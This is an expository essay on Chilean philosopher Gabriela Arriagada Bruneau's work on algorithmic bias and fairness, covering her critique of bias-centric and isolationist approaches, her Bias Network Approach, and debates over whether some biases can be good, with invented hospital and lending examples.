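# Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau's account of algorithmic bias and fairness

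## The first doctoral project: separating bias from unfairness

Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau is a Chilean philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence and data, and much of her work concerns bias in AI. She teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, where she holds a joint post in applied ethics and in mathematical and computational engineering. Systems that learn from past records often treat some groups of people worse than others. This matters a great deal when a hospital uses such a system to decide which patients to call in first. Computer scientists have developed many methods for measuring and reducing these differences. Arriagada Bruneau thinks the methods are useful, but argues that they do not by themselves make a system fair.

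Arriagada Bruneau developed this argument in a doctorate at the University of Leeds, which her CV dates from December 2018 to January 2025. The project changed considerably over that time. In a Leeds profile written in 2020 or later, she gave its title as "An Ethical Framework for Bias and Fairness in Data Science". Her supervisors then were the philosopher Vincent Müller and Mark Gilthorpe of the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics. She finished under Rob Lawlor with a thesis centred on a practical method for development teams, *The Bias Network Approach* (2024). The talks she lists give a rough idea of when the emphasis moved. She spoke on the concept of fairness in November 2020 and was still "reframing" bias and fairness in January 2023, but by June of that year her subject was a network of biases.

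### Two meanings of "bias"

To a statistician, a sample is biased if it misrepresents the population it comes from. A phone survey that reaches mostly retired people is biased in this sense, even if nobody behaved badly. In law, psychology and everyday speech, "bias" usually means prejudice against a person or group.

Bias and unfairness do not always occur together. Arriagada Bruneau starts from a 2019 report on AI ethics in which Jess Whittlestone and colleagues point out that a dataset can be statistically unbiased and still carry social bias. Suppose a company has a complete and accurate record of everyone it hired over twenty years. If its managers preferred men, a model that learns from the record will tend to prefer men too, and sampling the same hires more carefully will not help.

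### What fairness metrics measure

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups. Two common ones are enough to follow the argument.

Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the model selects. If the model picks 30% of the men who apply, it should also pick 30% of the women. In symbols, where Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects a person and A is the person's group:

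P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity looks only at the people whom the model ought to select, such as patients who really are ill. Among those people (Y = 1), the model should find the same share in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Both compare groups. *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of fairness in machine learning for health, also covers individual notions, which concern whether a model treats similar people alike, and causal ones, which concern how a person's group came to affect the prediction. A team cannot adopt every metric, because several of the standard definitions cannot all hold on the same dataset, except in edge cases (Zhang, 2022). Someone has to choose among them, and the data does not determine which to use.

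Another problem remains whichever metric is chosen. In an invented example, 100 patients live in a city and 100 in a rural district, and 40 in each place need specialist care. The city's records show all 40 cases, but the rural records show only 20 because the other 20 people never got to see a doctor. A hospital trains a model on these records, and the model flags 80% of the patients with a recorded need and nobody else.

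| | City | Rural district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients in need | 40 | 40 |
| Patients with a recorded need | 40 | 20 |
| Patients the model flags | 32 | 16 |
| Share of recorded need found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of real need found | 80% | 40% |

The model exactly satisfies equal opportunity when judged by the records, but it is half as likely to flag a rural patient who needs care as a city patient who needs it.

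The model does violate demographic parity, since it flags 32% of city patients and 16% of rural ones. But a team with only the records could suppose that rural people might be healthier. Forcing the two shares to match would not help much. The hospital would have to flag 16 more rural patients. If it drew them at random from the 80 with no recorded need, of whom 20 are ill, it would find about four more people who need care and raise about 12 false alarms. The model would then flag half of the rural patients who need care, still well short of 80%.

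The mechanism in this simple example also occurs in practice. Arriagada Bruneau cites Pot and colleagues (2021), who point out that in radiology, access to scans determines whose scans end up in the research data. The people with the best access are then the most likely to benefit from the resulting software.

Equal opportunity gives the right result in this example if one calculates it on real need, since 80% against 40% is a clear failure. The problem is therefore the label that the hospital feeds into the formula, not the formula itself. The example supports the claim that a good score on the available data does not establish fairness, but not the stronger claim that no number could capture what is unfair here.

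### Can an algorithm be unfair?

In her early project, described in the Leeds profile, Arriagada Bruneau placed bias and unfairness in different categories and concluded that AI systems, algorithms and datasets "cannot be unfair, but merely biased". She planned to develop a separate notion of "ethical fairness", linked to responsibility, judgement and action, which she thought the technical correction of biases could not supply.

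The profile is short and leaves some of the reasoning implicit, but the argument seems to run roughly as follows. Treating someone unfairly means doing something for which one can be held to account. A dataset does not act and cannot be held to account, and an algorithm calculates without weighing what anyone deserves. Either can be biased, meaning that it leans systematically in one direction, as a loaded die does. The unfairness comes from the people who build the system, rely on it and decide what happens to those it sorts.

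If this is right, "unfair algorithm" is a category mistake, meaning that it applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what colour Tuesday is. That seems too strong, because people often call exams, tax rules and voting systems unfair, and none of these makes judgements. One could reply that "unfair exam" is shorthand for an exam whose use treats some candidates unfairly. But then "unfair algorithm" can also be shorthand, for an unfair practice that involves an algorithm, and people who use the phrase need not be confused. Some would also say that a rule for sharing out a benefit can itself be unfair, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. The early argument is incomplete without a reason to reject that view, and the profile does not contain one.

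A more modest version of her claim still holds and is useful. Calling the algorithm unfair makes it easy to look no further than the algorithm. In the hospital example, someone decided to treat recorded need as if it were need, someone approved the model for use in the rural district, and a health authority left that district short of doctors. An investigator can't identify any of them from a fairness score for the model. Her insistence on responsibility and action gives the investigator a reason to look for them, whether or not "unfair algorithm" is legitimate shorthand.

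Arriagada Bruneau appears to have relaxed the strict version herself. In her final thesis, she writes of models that make "unfair predictions", which is hard to reconcile with the view that only people and their actions can be unfair. There she makes a weaker demand that is much easier to defend, that bias and fairness be "conceptually independent", so that neither gets its meaning from the other.

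### The bias-centric view of fairness

Arriagada Bruneau begins the later version of the argument by correcting Whittlestone and colleagues, who say that people often conflate "bias" and "fairness". She agrees that people conflate two terms, but thinks the terms are "bias" and "unfairness".

The inference she is targeting depends on this distinction. Nobody thinks that bias and fairness are the same thing, but if bias and *unfairness* are the same thing, then removing the bias removes the unfairness, and what is left must be fair. She calls this assumption the bias-centric view of fairness. Her example is a survey by Mehrabi and colleagues (2021), who define fairness in decision-making as the absence of prejudice or favouritism towards a person or group, and an unfair algorithm as one whose decisions are skewed towards some group. On that definition, fairness requires nothing beyond removing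 the skew.

She traces the assumption largely to technocentrism, the habit of answering social or ethical problems of technology with more technology. Many technocentrists accept that AI systems pick up human prejudice, but they expect a better technique to remove it. A team with that expectation will naturally prefer an idea of fairness that it can compute, and bias in the statistical sense can be computed. She finds the pattern in medicine, where Gichoya and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers evaluate bias mostly with statistics such as the true-positive rate. Equal opportunity compares the same rate, which was equal in the hospital example.

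Other critics she cites are more worried about politics. Bui and Noble (2020) object that companies try to "unbias" their products without addressing the inequalities of power that shape those products. Julia Powles (2018) argues that the fixation on bias serves large technology companies by drawing attention away from regulation. These claims about motives and effects could be true even if every metric worked perfectly. They give a reason to distrust some of the enthusiasm for debiasing, but they do not show that any particular debiased system is unfair.

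Arriagada Bruneau also takes from Jamie Brandon (2021) the worry that debiasing can destroy evidence. Brandon compares a biased model to a report on the wage gap. Managers learn from the uncomfortable result that something is wrong, and an analyst who corrects it hides the problem. This is persuasive for a model that a company uses to study its own past decisions, but much less so for one that decides which patients to call in, since those patients suffer if it is left uncorrected. A hospital could also keep the uncorrected results on file and use a corrected model on the ward, which would address most of Brandon's concern.

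The charge of technocentrism does not fit some current technical work well, because that work already takes in a good deal of social context. Zhang, for instance, treats fairness as a causal problem and connects it to health equity, which requires that nobody miss out on good health because of their social position. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026) presents a way to train models that address both direct and indirect forms of bias in healthcare. The method is "path-specific" because it separates the routes by which a person's group can affect a prediction, so that a developer can block some and leave others open. A route through biology might be acceptable, for example, while a route through poor access to clinics is not. Somebody still has to decide which routes are unfair, though, and Arriagada Bruneau can reasonably say that this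 is an ethical judgement and that the software only applies it.

### Why the data is hard to fix

Deleting ethnicity from the data often fails to stop a model from discriminating by ethnicity, because the remaining data can contain proxy variables, which are information that reveals what was deleted. A person's postcode, surname or first language can each be a strong clue to their ethnicity, so a model can learn patterns tied to ethnicity without being given the label.

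More sophisticated remedies keep the labels and use them. A developer can re-sample the data, so that cases from a neglected group appear more often, or re-weight it, so that each of those cases counts for more. Arriagada Bruneau cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2021), who argues that these fixes work only if developers know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and have full labels for those features and every proxy. In practice, developers rarely meet both conditions. Labelling every relevant feature in a large collection of images, text or video is unrealistic, collecting sensitive information about people is burdensome, and different datasets often use different categories.

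The hospital example suggests a further difficulty that complete group labels would not solve. Suppose the hospital knows exactly who lives in the rural district and counts each recorded rural case twice. The totals now match at 40 each, but the extra weight goes to people who managed to see a doctor. The 20 who did not are still recorded as healthy, so the model still learns that people like them need no care.

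Hooker concludes that developers' design choices also affect how much harm a model does. Arriagada Bruneau uses this to argue that developers are accountable for those choices and cannot blame everything on bad data. That seems right, but it only counts against relying on *data* fixes. A committed technocentrist could accept this and work on better model design. To show that technical fixes in general fall short, she needs cases like the missing rural patients, where the cause is who can get to a clinic.

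Her work with epidemiologists and data scientists at Leeds bears on this sort of case. Her CV lists two conference papers with Georgia Tomova, Peter Tennant and Gilthorpe: one from 2021 on the dangers of "causally unaware" ethical frameworks for health data, and one from 2022 on the transparency, explainability and interpretability of algorithms. In a closely related conference abstract, *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, the same four people call a model transparent if there is enough information about what went into it and why, and explainable if people can describe how it computes its output. To interpret a model, people must also know why it behaves as it does, which requires knowing where the data came from, what each variable means and how the variables relate.

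By these definitions, the hospital's model could be both transparent and explainable. An engineer could list every field in the records and trace each prediction back to them without learning that an empty rural record can mean "no doctor nearby" as well as "no illness". Tomova and colleagues conclude that fairness and justice are achievable only with full interpretability, which requires causal knowledge. Their abstract is too short to include a defence of this strong claim, and a model might happen to treat people fairly without anyone understanding why. It is more plausible that full interpretability is needed to *know* that a model is fair.

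### What fairness is, if it is more than the absence of bias

Arriagada Bruneau says in the final thesis that fairness also involves ensuring "equity, justice, and inclusivity". She does not develop the theory of ethical fairness that she promised in the early project. One of the six chapters is on how to define bias and another is on responsibility, but none is about fairness.

This leaves a gap, because the three words can support different decisions. Suppose the hospital discovers the missing rural patients. It could aim to reach the same share of real need in both places. It could put rural patients first for a while, to make up for past neglect. Or it could ask people in the district what they want from the service before changing anything. Each has some claim to be the fair response, and the hospital may not be able to afford them all. Her account explains why a good score was not enough,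 but it gives little help in choosing between these options. Other philosophers have tried to fill this gap. *Beyond Bias and Discrimination* (Tiribelli, 2023) summarises a paper Tiribelli wrote with Benedetta Giovanola, which draws on moral philosophy to treat fairness in medical algorithms as an ethical value in its own right.

Despite the gap, Arriagada Bruneau still wants developers to use their metrics, though she expects readers to suspect otherwise. She calls technical methods for reducing bias "crucial" and says they have worked against specific problems, such as datasets that contain too few people from some group. But she argues that they should not be the "sole or primary means" by which developers understand and deal with bias.

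Few people would defend "sole", so the real disagreement is over "primary", and the answer probably varies from case to case. If a skin-cancer model fails on dark skin because the developers collected too few pictures of it, the main remedy is technical, which is to collect more pictures. But if the model misses rural patients because they have no doctor, what they mainly need is a doctor. A developer has to find out which kind of problem it is before choosing a tool. That is difficult for a team that habitually assigns each bias to a single step of the work and corrects it there, which Arriagada Bruneau calls the isolationist approach.

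## How biases connect across data, modelling and use

Arriagada Bruneau came across the isolationist approach while working on a policy project. In 2022, through her work at Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, she joined a study of harmful bias in AI for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. She and the engineer Claudia López, with help from the sociologist Alexandra Davidoff, reviewed what researchers had written about where bias comes from and how to reduce it. She also used the reviews in her thesis, and they led to her second criticism of the field. A colleague, Alfonso Donoso, suggested the word "isolationist" after hearing her present the findings.

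### The pipeline

Arriagada Bruneau and López first combined the steps that recur in 26 publications into a common pipeline for making an AI system. A team defines a problem, collects or generates data, and then cleans and labels it. The team trains and compares models, picks one and builds it into a working system, whose output somebody has to interpret. Feedback can arrive while the team is developing the model or after people start using it.

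The 26 publications vary more than this sequence suggests. Those with an explicit pipeline divide it into two to seven steps, and only five of them include feedback as a separate step.

*A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers* (Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff, 2025) identifies biases at each step. The table below gives examples, along with remedies from the thesis.

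| Step | Biases that researchers place there | Remedies that researchers propose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defining the problem | Institutional and historical bias | Identify sensitive groups and attributes |
| Collecting data | Sampling, measurement and self-selection bias; people giving the answers they think others want | Examine existing datasets, sources and instruments |
| Cleaning and labelling | Prejudiced labels | Check the quality of the labelling |
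| Building the model | Confirmation bias; aggregation bias (fitting one pattern to groups that differ) | Adversarial debiasing (penalising a model if a second model can guess a person's group from its output) |
| Using the system | A mismatch between design and use; feedback that gathers biased data | Few: involve affected communities, make the model easier to interpret |
| Interpreting the output | Confirmation and recall bias; users gaming the system | Few: as above |

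Arriagada Bruneau found that remedies were scarce in the later steps. Few researchers offered ways to check whether a finished model meets the project's aims, or whether its predictions hold up for different parts of the population. She supports this with examples rather than a count, so it is hard to say how large the gap is. But a gap at this stage is worrying, because people often discover a system's unforeseen effects only once it is in use.

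The APEC project also held a two-day online workshop in May 2023, where about 20 practitioners a day from government, business, universities and civil society placed biases and remedies on the same pipeline. According to APEC's *Best Practices to Detect and Avoid Harmful Biases in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), nearly 60% of their entries fell in the first three steps. Data processing and the algorithmic model each received less than 5%, although researchers have named many biases in the modelling step. This may be partly because computer scientists publish methods for fixing models, while a mixed group is more likely to think of who framed the problem and whom the data leaves out.

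### What the isolationist approach misses

Arriagada Bruneau has two main objections to the isolationist habit of correcting each bias only at its own step.

One problem with sorting biases into a table by stage is that it hides context. A team that files sampling bias under "data collection" will look for a better sample. It is less likely to ask why it chose those records, or who decided what the model should predict. The team can also miss a common cause of two biases listed in different rows.

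The other objection is that a bias can return after a team has corrected it. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example sends doctors to the rural district, finds the 20 patients missing from its records and adds them to the data. The first model then works well. A year later the hospital retrains it on ordinary clinic records. The district still has hardly any doctors, so the gap comes back even though the original correction was sound.

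Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues also worry that a long list of separate biases can overwhelm a small team with no training in ethics, especially if each bias seems to need its own tool.

These are good reasons to avoid the isolationist approach, but the reviews are weaker evidence that developers follow it, because they cover what researchers publish. Someone inventing a method for sampling bias has good reason to study it on its own, and a developer who uses the method may still think carefully about the rest of the project. The reviews do suggest that such a developer will find little help in the literature in working out how biases are connected. To find out whether development teams think in an isolationist way, one would have to watch them work.

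The APEC workshop can't settle this either, because participants had to sort biases by step, using a pipeline that Arriagada Bruneau supplied. APEC's resulting advice includes interdisciplinary teams and the involvement of affected communities, which she would welcome. It also includes a definition of fairness that developers can measure, which fits less comfortably with her criticism of the bias-centric view. She and her colleagues admit that a pipeline hides how often developers repeat earlier steps, but they keep it because most developers already know it.

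### How one bias leads to another

Researchers usually sort AI biases into three categories. Technical bias comes from data and computation, societal bias from social inequality, and cognitive bias from human judgement. Arriagada Bruneau uses the same categories but focuses more on how they affect one another.

In her general example, a societal bias skews the way a team defines its problem. The team then gathers skewed data, which shapes the model and what happens when people use it. In the hospital example, the societal bias is a health authority's years of neglect of the rural district. The developers, who all live in the city, make an error of judgement when they assume that past records show who needs a specialist. They train a model on records that undercount rural patients, which is a technical bias. The hospital then calls in mostly city patients, whose appointments produce more records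 for the next model to learn from.

That last step creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects the data it later learns from. Arriagada Bruneau's example is voice assistants. She cites research showing that they work better for native English speakers, and reasons that other people will therefore use them less. The company then collects less of those people's speech, so the assistant has less chance to learn to understand them.

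Balancing the data once may not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company starts with recordings from 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 other people. The assistant works less well for the second group, perhaps because their accents vary more. After each update, 90% of the native speakers keep using it but only 70% of the others do. If the company retrains each time on whoever is left, native speakers make up 56% of the voices after one round, 62% after two and 68% after three. This happens even if the assistant never gets worse for the others. If it does get worse as their share falls, they will leave faster.

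The company could break the loop by paying people with a range of accents to record speech, so that its data no longer depends on who likes the product. The fix is fairly ordinary, but someone has to notice the loop first, and inspecting the original dataset would not have revealed it because that dataset was balanced.

A study of lending gives firmer evidence that such loops can mislead developers. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a model retrained on the bank's customers has no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, simulated ten rounds of lending and retraining. In one dataset, 22.0% of all applicants default, but the share of defaulters in the training data fell to 17.1% when the model learned only from approved applicants. One remedy is to have the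 model predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid and then train on those predictions. This raised the share to 26.8%, about as far above the true rate as 17.1% was below it.

That remedy nevertheless had the highest accuracy of the seven strategies Scarone compared. A bank that judged its models by accuracy would have picked it and concluded that things were improving. This is close to Arriagada Bruneau's worry that a fix that looks good at one step can cause trouble over the whole cycle.

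But Scarone found the problem with statistics, and two of the other technical remedies kept the share of defaulters close to the true rate. Scarone also proposes that the bank approve a small fraction of the people it would normally reject and see what happens. In the simulation, approving 2–5% was enough to show how serious the loop was. So thinking about how biases connect doesn't require abandoning technical work. The bank still faces an ethical choice, because some of those borrowers will default and may end up worse off. Scarone reports a small loss in the model's performance, but that doesn't settle whether the bank may run this experiment on its customers.

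### Ethics as a continuing process

Arriagada Bruneau takes a sociotechnical view, treating an AI system as people, institutions and technology that shape one another. She draws on Chris Clegg (2000), who argued that design continues after a system goes live, because users keep adapting it. He also thought designers should plan the social and technical sides together and give neither priority.

She then turns to three critics of the lists of ethical principles that companies and governments have published for AI. Brent Mittelstadt (2019) compares AI with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping patients, owe them specific duties and can face malpractice claims. AI developers have no comparable common aim or professional accountability, so they are much less bound by a principle such as "be fair". Thilo Hagendorff (2020) reviewed 22 sets of guidelines and found them too remote from technical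 work. He wants a more detailed "microethics", and points to datasheets, which are standard questions about who made a dataset and why. Luke Munn (2023) calls the principles useless, and objects that people who describe a model as "biased" often assume it needs only a small adjustment.

She mainly takes from them Mittelstadt's idea that "Ethics is a process, not a destination". A team has to return to a project's ethical questions as the system and its uses change, rather than settle them with a checklist at the start. This makes sense if biases can come back in the way she describes.

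The three critics also worry about power and incentives, but Arriagada Bruneau does less with this part of their argument. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and Hagendorff wants legal frameworks for audits. Arriagada Bruneau's method, the Bias Network Approach, is for teams that already want to behave ethically. She acknowledges that a company that puts profit before public safety may ignore it.

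Her most direct source is a 2019 paper in which Claude Draude and colleagues apply feminist theories of knowledge to algorithms. They take the idea of situated knowledges from Donna Haraway, who holds that people always know things from a particular position, which lets them see some things and hides others. Developers therefore risk mistaking their own position for that of the people who will use the system. Draude and colleagues also draw on Sandra Harding's idea of strong objectivity, which requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine their subject. Harding thinks that people whom research has usually left out can help, because they notice things that insiders take for granted. She believes that even a little distance from their training can be enough for researchers to see a problem differently, and she does not ask them to escape it altogether.

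Draude and colleagues turn these ideas into four sets of questions, which they want developers to ask repeatedly:

- People: who is involved or affected, and who benefits?
- Place: where does the data come from, and how did someone collect it?
- Power: who has power over whom, and could the relationship be more equal?
- Participation: who takes part in the design?

Asking about place might have led the hospital's team to the clinics that produced the records, and so to the district with hardly any doctors. Asking about participation might have brought in someone who lives there. Draude and colleagues concede that developers may not be able to act on their recommendations straight away, and Arriagada Bruneau wants her method to help them do so.

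Arriagada Bruneau's method relies on experts from other fields for an outside view. This fits Harding's advice to start from outside a discipline, but only partly fits Harding's emphasis on people whom research has excluded. A university ethicist can question an engineer's assumptions but may not know what it is like to live three hours from a doctor.

### Should developers stop talking about bias?

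Mike Zajko (2021) also wants a sociotechnical approach, but he would often replace the word "bias" with a more specific concept of inequality, where one is available. He complains that the term "societal bias" identifies a problem without indicating what would be better, so efforts to remove it tend to leave the existing social order in place. A team worried about "racial bias" would instead study how racial inequality works and how it combines with other hierarchies. It could then aim for equality rather than just a less biased model.

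Arriagada Bruneau thinks this asks too much of developers. They would need a deep understanding of race, gender, colonialism and much else, and she doubts that this would reliably change their decisions. She also sees no reason why a definition of societal bias should include an account of what is desirable. Finally, she argues that a focus on inequality could lead people to neglect technical problems. She would first sort biases into the three categories, then use ideas about specific inequalities to explain what the team has found.

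The technical objection is the strongest of these. Arriagada Bruneau compares training a neural network to looking for the lowest point in a mountain range at night. The walker may stop in one valley without knowing about a deeper one nearby. A model can likewise settle on a solution that works well in general but badly for one group. Social inequality may explain why the data contains so few people from that group, but it doesn't explain why training stopped at this solution rather than a better one.

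Zajko could reply that he never proposed to give up the technical vocabulary. He says that people should *often* drop "bias" where a better concept exists, and there may well be no better concept than "sampling bias". He could also say that the demand on developers is smaller than it looks. He expects a developer who faces racial bias to understand what race is and how racial inequality works, but a hospital's developers also have to learn what its diagnostic codes mean, and nobody thinks that unreasonable. He wants experts from other disciplines involved from the beginning, so a sociologist could supply much of the knowledge. Arriagada Bruneau's solution is very similar.

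She is probably right in her second objection that a definition of bias need not specify what is desirable. But her account then has to specify this elsewhere, and she has not developed a theory of fairness that would do so.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to start. Zajko wants people to name the social problem before anyone formulates a technical one. If the hospital begins with "unequal access to doctors", it may ask whether to buy a model at all, whereas starting with "sampling bias" may lead it only to rebalance the data. But a team that talks only about access could overlook that its records are a poor measure of need. Zajko's order seems better while a project is still undecided, and Arriagada Bruneau's seems more useful once a team has data and a model to repair.

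### Is a list of biases already a network?

Other researchers had followed bias through the whole life of a system before Arriagada Bruneau did. Harini Suresh and John Guttag (2021) trace sources of harm from data collection to deployment, and their paper is one of the 26 in her review. Reva Schwartz and colleagues (2022), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide biases into systemic, human, and statistical and computational biases, which roughly match her three categories. They also discuss feedback loops. Arriagada Bruneau credits them with presenting the categories as connected, but says they do not take the idea further.

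The list of biases that Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues compiled from earlier work includes feedback loops, which link one step to another, so researchers had already noticed that biases connect. It is more convincing to claim only that most of the literature catalogues biases and gives a development team little help in tracing how one leads to another.

Cataloguing biases is different from tracing how they connect. The table above lists sampling bias and confirmation bias in separate rows, but it doesn't show whether a team stopped looking for missing patients because the early results were what it expected. The sorting is also less certain than it looks. In the thesis, cognitive biases belong mainly to model development, while in the 2025 article they are prominent at the beginning and end of the pipeline. If the same review can support both descriptions, a team may learn more by asking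 what a bias affects than by deciding which step it belongs to.

Tracing the connections between biases, however, is much more work than listing them. With 20 biases, each could influence the other 19, which makes 380 possible links. If the list overwhelms a small team, a complete map would be far worse. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues suggest concentrating on the sources and biases with the most impact, which is sensible if the team can identify them.

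More recent technical work does not fit neatly on either side of her distinction. Scarone also proposes a measure called Uniform Bias, which compares how often an outcome occurs in one group with how often it occurs in the whole dataset:

b = 1 − (rate in the group) / (rate in the whole dataset)

In the original hospital records, 20% of rural patients and 30% of all patients have a recorded need, so the rural district scores 1 − 0.20/0.30, or about 0.33. It has a third fewer recorded cases than it would if the rates were equal. Scarone's method then calculates which real records to add or delete to make the groups' rates match. This correction is useful, but it applies to only one step.

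The lending simulation, by contrast, tracks how a bank's decisions affect the data it will use next, and measures how much damage they do. This goes further than a map with an arrow from one bias to another, which may show only a suspected link. A hospital that suspected such a loop could test for it in a similar way, by examining a random sample of the patients its model had not selected.

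## Defining bias, and whether a bias can be good

A team that wants to trace how biases connect has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose the developers of a skin-cancer model collect extra pictures of dark skin. They could be removing a bias from their data or adding a useful one. Arriagada Bruneau discusses such cases in the third chapter of her thesis (dated February 2024, with the final version deposited at Leeds in March 2025). She compares a negative view, on which a bias is a failing, with a neutral view, on which it is a tendency that can do harm or good.

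### Bias as a departure from a norm

Her main source for the negative view is Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). Kelly defines a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A judge who regularly gives longer sentences to members of one ethnic group is biased, because the errors follow a pattern and break a norm of impartiality. A judge who sentences at random is also a bad judge, but not a biased one, because the errors have no pattern.

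Kelly also allows for a non-pejorative sense of "bias". A loaded coin is biased because it departs from the standard set by a fair one, but calling it biased is not a criticism. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues against positing this non-pejorative sense. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), where he disputes that every non-evaluative use of "bias" is a misuse. The exchange came too late for the thesis to address, but it matters to the thesis because the neutral view has little support if Berker is right.

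Kelly also points out that "not biased" does not mean "unbiased", because only something that could be biased can be unbiased. The number 17, for example, is neither biased nor unbiased. Arriagada Bruneau endorses this distinction in a footnote. It makes little practical difference for a model that ranks patients, since such a model certainly could be biased.

She then turns to implicit bias. Jennifer Saul (2013) describes unconscious tendencies to associate certain traits with members of particular social groups. A manager who sincerely believes in equal treatment might still rate a CV lower when it has a woman's name. Saul thinks such tendencies make people's judgements seriously unfair, even though nobody intends it. Sally Haslanger (2015) connects these mental habits to the social structures they help maintain. She also thinks people are responsible for their biases to the extent that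 they can control or change them.

### Bias as a tendency that makes learning possible

Louise Antony uses "bias" for any inclination of temperament or outlook. In *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), she accepts that the word usually suggests something bad, but argues that bias in her neutral sense is crucial to human life. In a 2016 paper that Arriagada Bruneau discusses at length, Antony builds on W. V. Quine's idea that learners must start with some innate sense of which things are alike. To learn from burning a hand on a white stove, a child has to group it with other stoves rather than with other white objects. The child can't get this sense of similarity entirely from experience, because learning from experience requires it.

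Such tendencies can still mislead people. If nearly all of a society's experts have been men, people may come to hear a deep voice as a sign of expertise. Once many women are experts too, the sign is no longer reliable. Antony suggests asking what people are trying to detect, what sign they use, whether the two occur together, and what maintains that link. A bias is pernicious if the sign no longer reliably indicates what people are trying to detect. One remedy is to change the surroundings, for example by making sure people with higher voices also hold positions of authority.

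Antony's questions work well on the invented hospital from the earlier sections. Its target is need and its sign is recorded need, but in the rural district recorded need does not match actual need. Someone with a neutral view of bias could find this problem as easily as someone with a negative view.

Andy Clark's version of the neutral view comes from his theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts when the predictions are wrong. The brain gives more weight to either the prediction or the input, depending on which it estimates to be more reliable. In thick fog, for example, a driver who knows the road may depend more on expectation than on sight. Clark considers this weighting a kind of bias, and it affects both what people seem to see and what they conclude from it. He thinks it also lets people act quickly on limited information.

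Machine learning also relies on a kind of bias. Suppose a hospital's records show that 60-year-olds with a certain symptom needed surgery and 40-year-olds did not. To predict whether a 50-year-old will need it, a model has to assume something beyond the records, perhaps that need rises smoothly with age. Computer scientists call such an assumption an inductive bias. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) explain in *Why we need biased AI* that a model without any inductive bias could not generalise beyond its training data.

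### Two proposals for useful bias

Arriagada Bruneau argues mainly against two papers that apply the neutral view to AI. Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack (2021), in *Not all biases are bad*, judge biases in radiology by their effect on equity. A difference in life expectancy is inequitable if it comes from unequal access to healthcare, but not if it comes from one group's preference for riskier sports. They suggest that researchers should sometimes oversample underserved patients, which means including more of them than their share of the population. They would also oversample people with darker skin when training a model to detect skin diseases, because some colour contrasts are harder to see on dark skin.

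Their example of a rare disease shows why a representative dataset may not be enough. A dataset could include everyone who has the disease and still contain too few cases to train a reliable model. Those patients would then get worse care than people with common illnesses.

Fabi and Hagendorff go further and argue that developers should choose training data that reflects how people ought to behave. A social media company could train its recommendation system on users who read slowly and comment thoughtfully. A carmaker could train a self-driving car only on safe drivers, and the maker of a chatbot could favour text that editors have checked.

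Fabi and Hagendorff also propose copying some human cognitive biases, because a rule that ignores most of the available information can work better under uncertainty. They cite a 2020 comparison of 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 datasets, in which simple models predicted better than more complex ones. This supports using simple models for forecasting, but not copying human biases in particular. A spam filter by Taniguchi and colleagues (2018) is more direct evidence. It used two human habits of reasoning, including inferring "if B, then A" from "if A, then B", and outperformed existing methods on small, skewed datasets. Fabi and Hagendorff found few other examples and describe their paper as a tentative first step.

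### Is a correction a bias or a filter?

Arriagada Bruneau worries that talk of good biases encourages technocentrism, because it suggests that rebalancing the data deals with the problem. The warning is fair, but it is a weak objection to Pot and colleagues, who describe bias as "first and foremost, a social problem" and say that better technology alone will not solve it.

Her more important reply is that a corrective choice is not a bias. A bias distorts, while choosing reliable sources or adding pictures of dark skin makes a model more accurate. She would call choosing reliable sources a filter and adding the pictures a methodological choice.

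However, whether a choice distorts depends on what the data is for. In an invented example, 90% of a population has light skin and 10% has dark skin, and a disease affects 4% of light-skinned people and 1% of dark-skinned people. A team can afford 10,000 pictures, one per person.

| | Representative sample | Balanced sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with light skin | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| People with dark skin | 1,000 | 5,000 |
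| Cases on light skin | 360 | 200 |
| Cases on dark skin | 10 | 50 |
| Share of the sample with the disease | 3.7% | 2.5% |

If the team wants to know how common the disease is, the balanced sample gives the wrong answer, and a statistician would rightly call it biased. But for training a model to recognise the disease on dark skin, 50 examples are much better than 10. So her distinction can work only after someone has said what the data is for. Pot and colleagues make a similar point when they ask whether an unbiased dataset should represent a hospital's own patients or everyone who lives nearby.

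Iannessi, Beaumont and Bertrand (2021), in *Letter to the editor*, object to deliberate oversampling but would still call it a bias. They fear that balancing the groups developers have identified could make a model worse for other groups, including ones nobody has thought of. They compare a biased model to a weighing scale that subtracts five kilograms from rich people's readings. Subtracting five kilograms from poor people's readings too would treat everyone equally but make every reading wrong. They would rather repair the scale or, failing that, warn the people who use it.

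The scale is a poor analogy for the skin pictures. Collecting more pictures is more like testing the scale on a wider range of people than adding a second error to cancel the first. But the worry about other groups is reasonable, because the cases on light skin drop from 360 to 200 in the table, and the model might get worse at spotting them. In their *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, Pot and Prainsack (2021) say they recommend oversampling only in very specific cases and do not want to lower the quality of anyone's care.

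Arriagada Bruneau's disagreement with Fabi and Hagendorff is partly about the meaning of "bias". They use the word for any tendency or presetting, and also describe their proposals as "filters", while she reserves "bias" for distortions. Both sides could accept the same plan for a chatbot and disagree only about what to call it.

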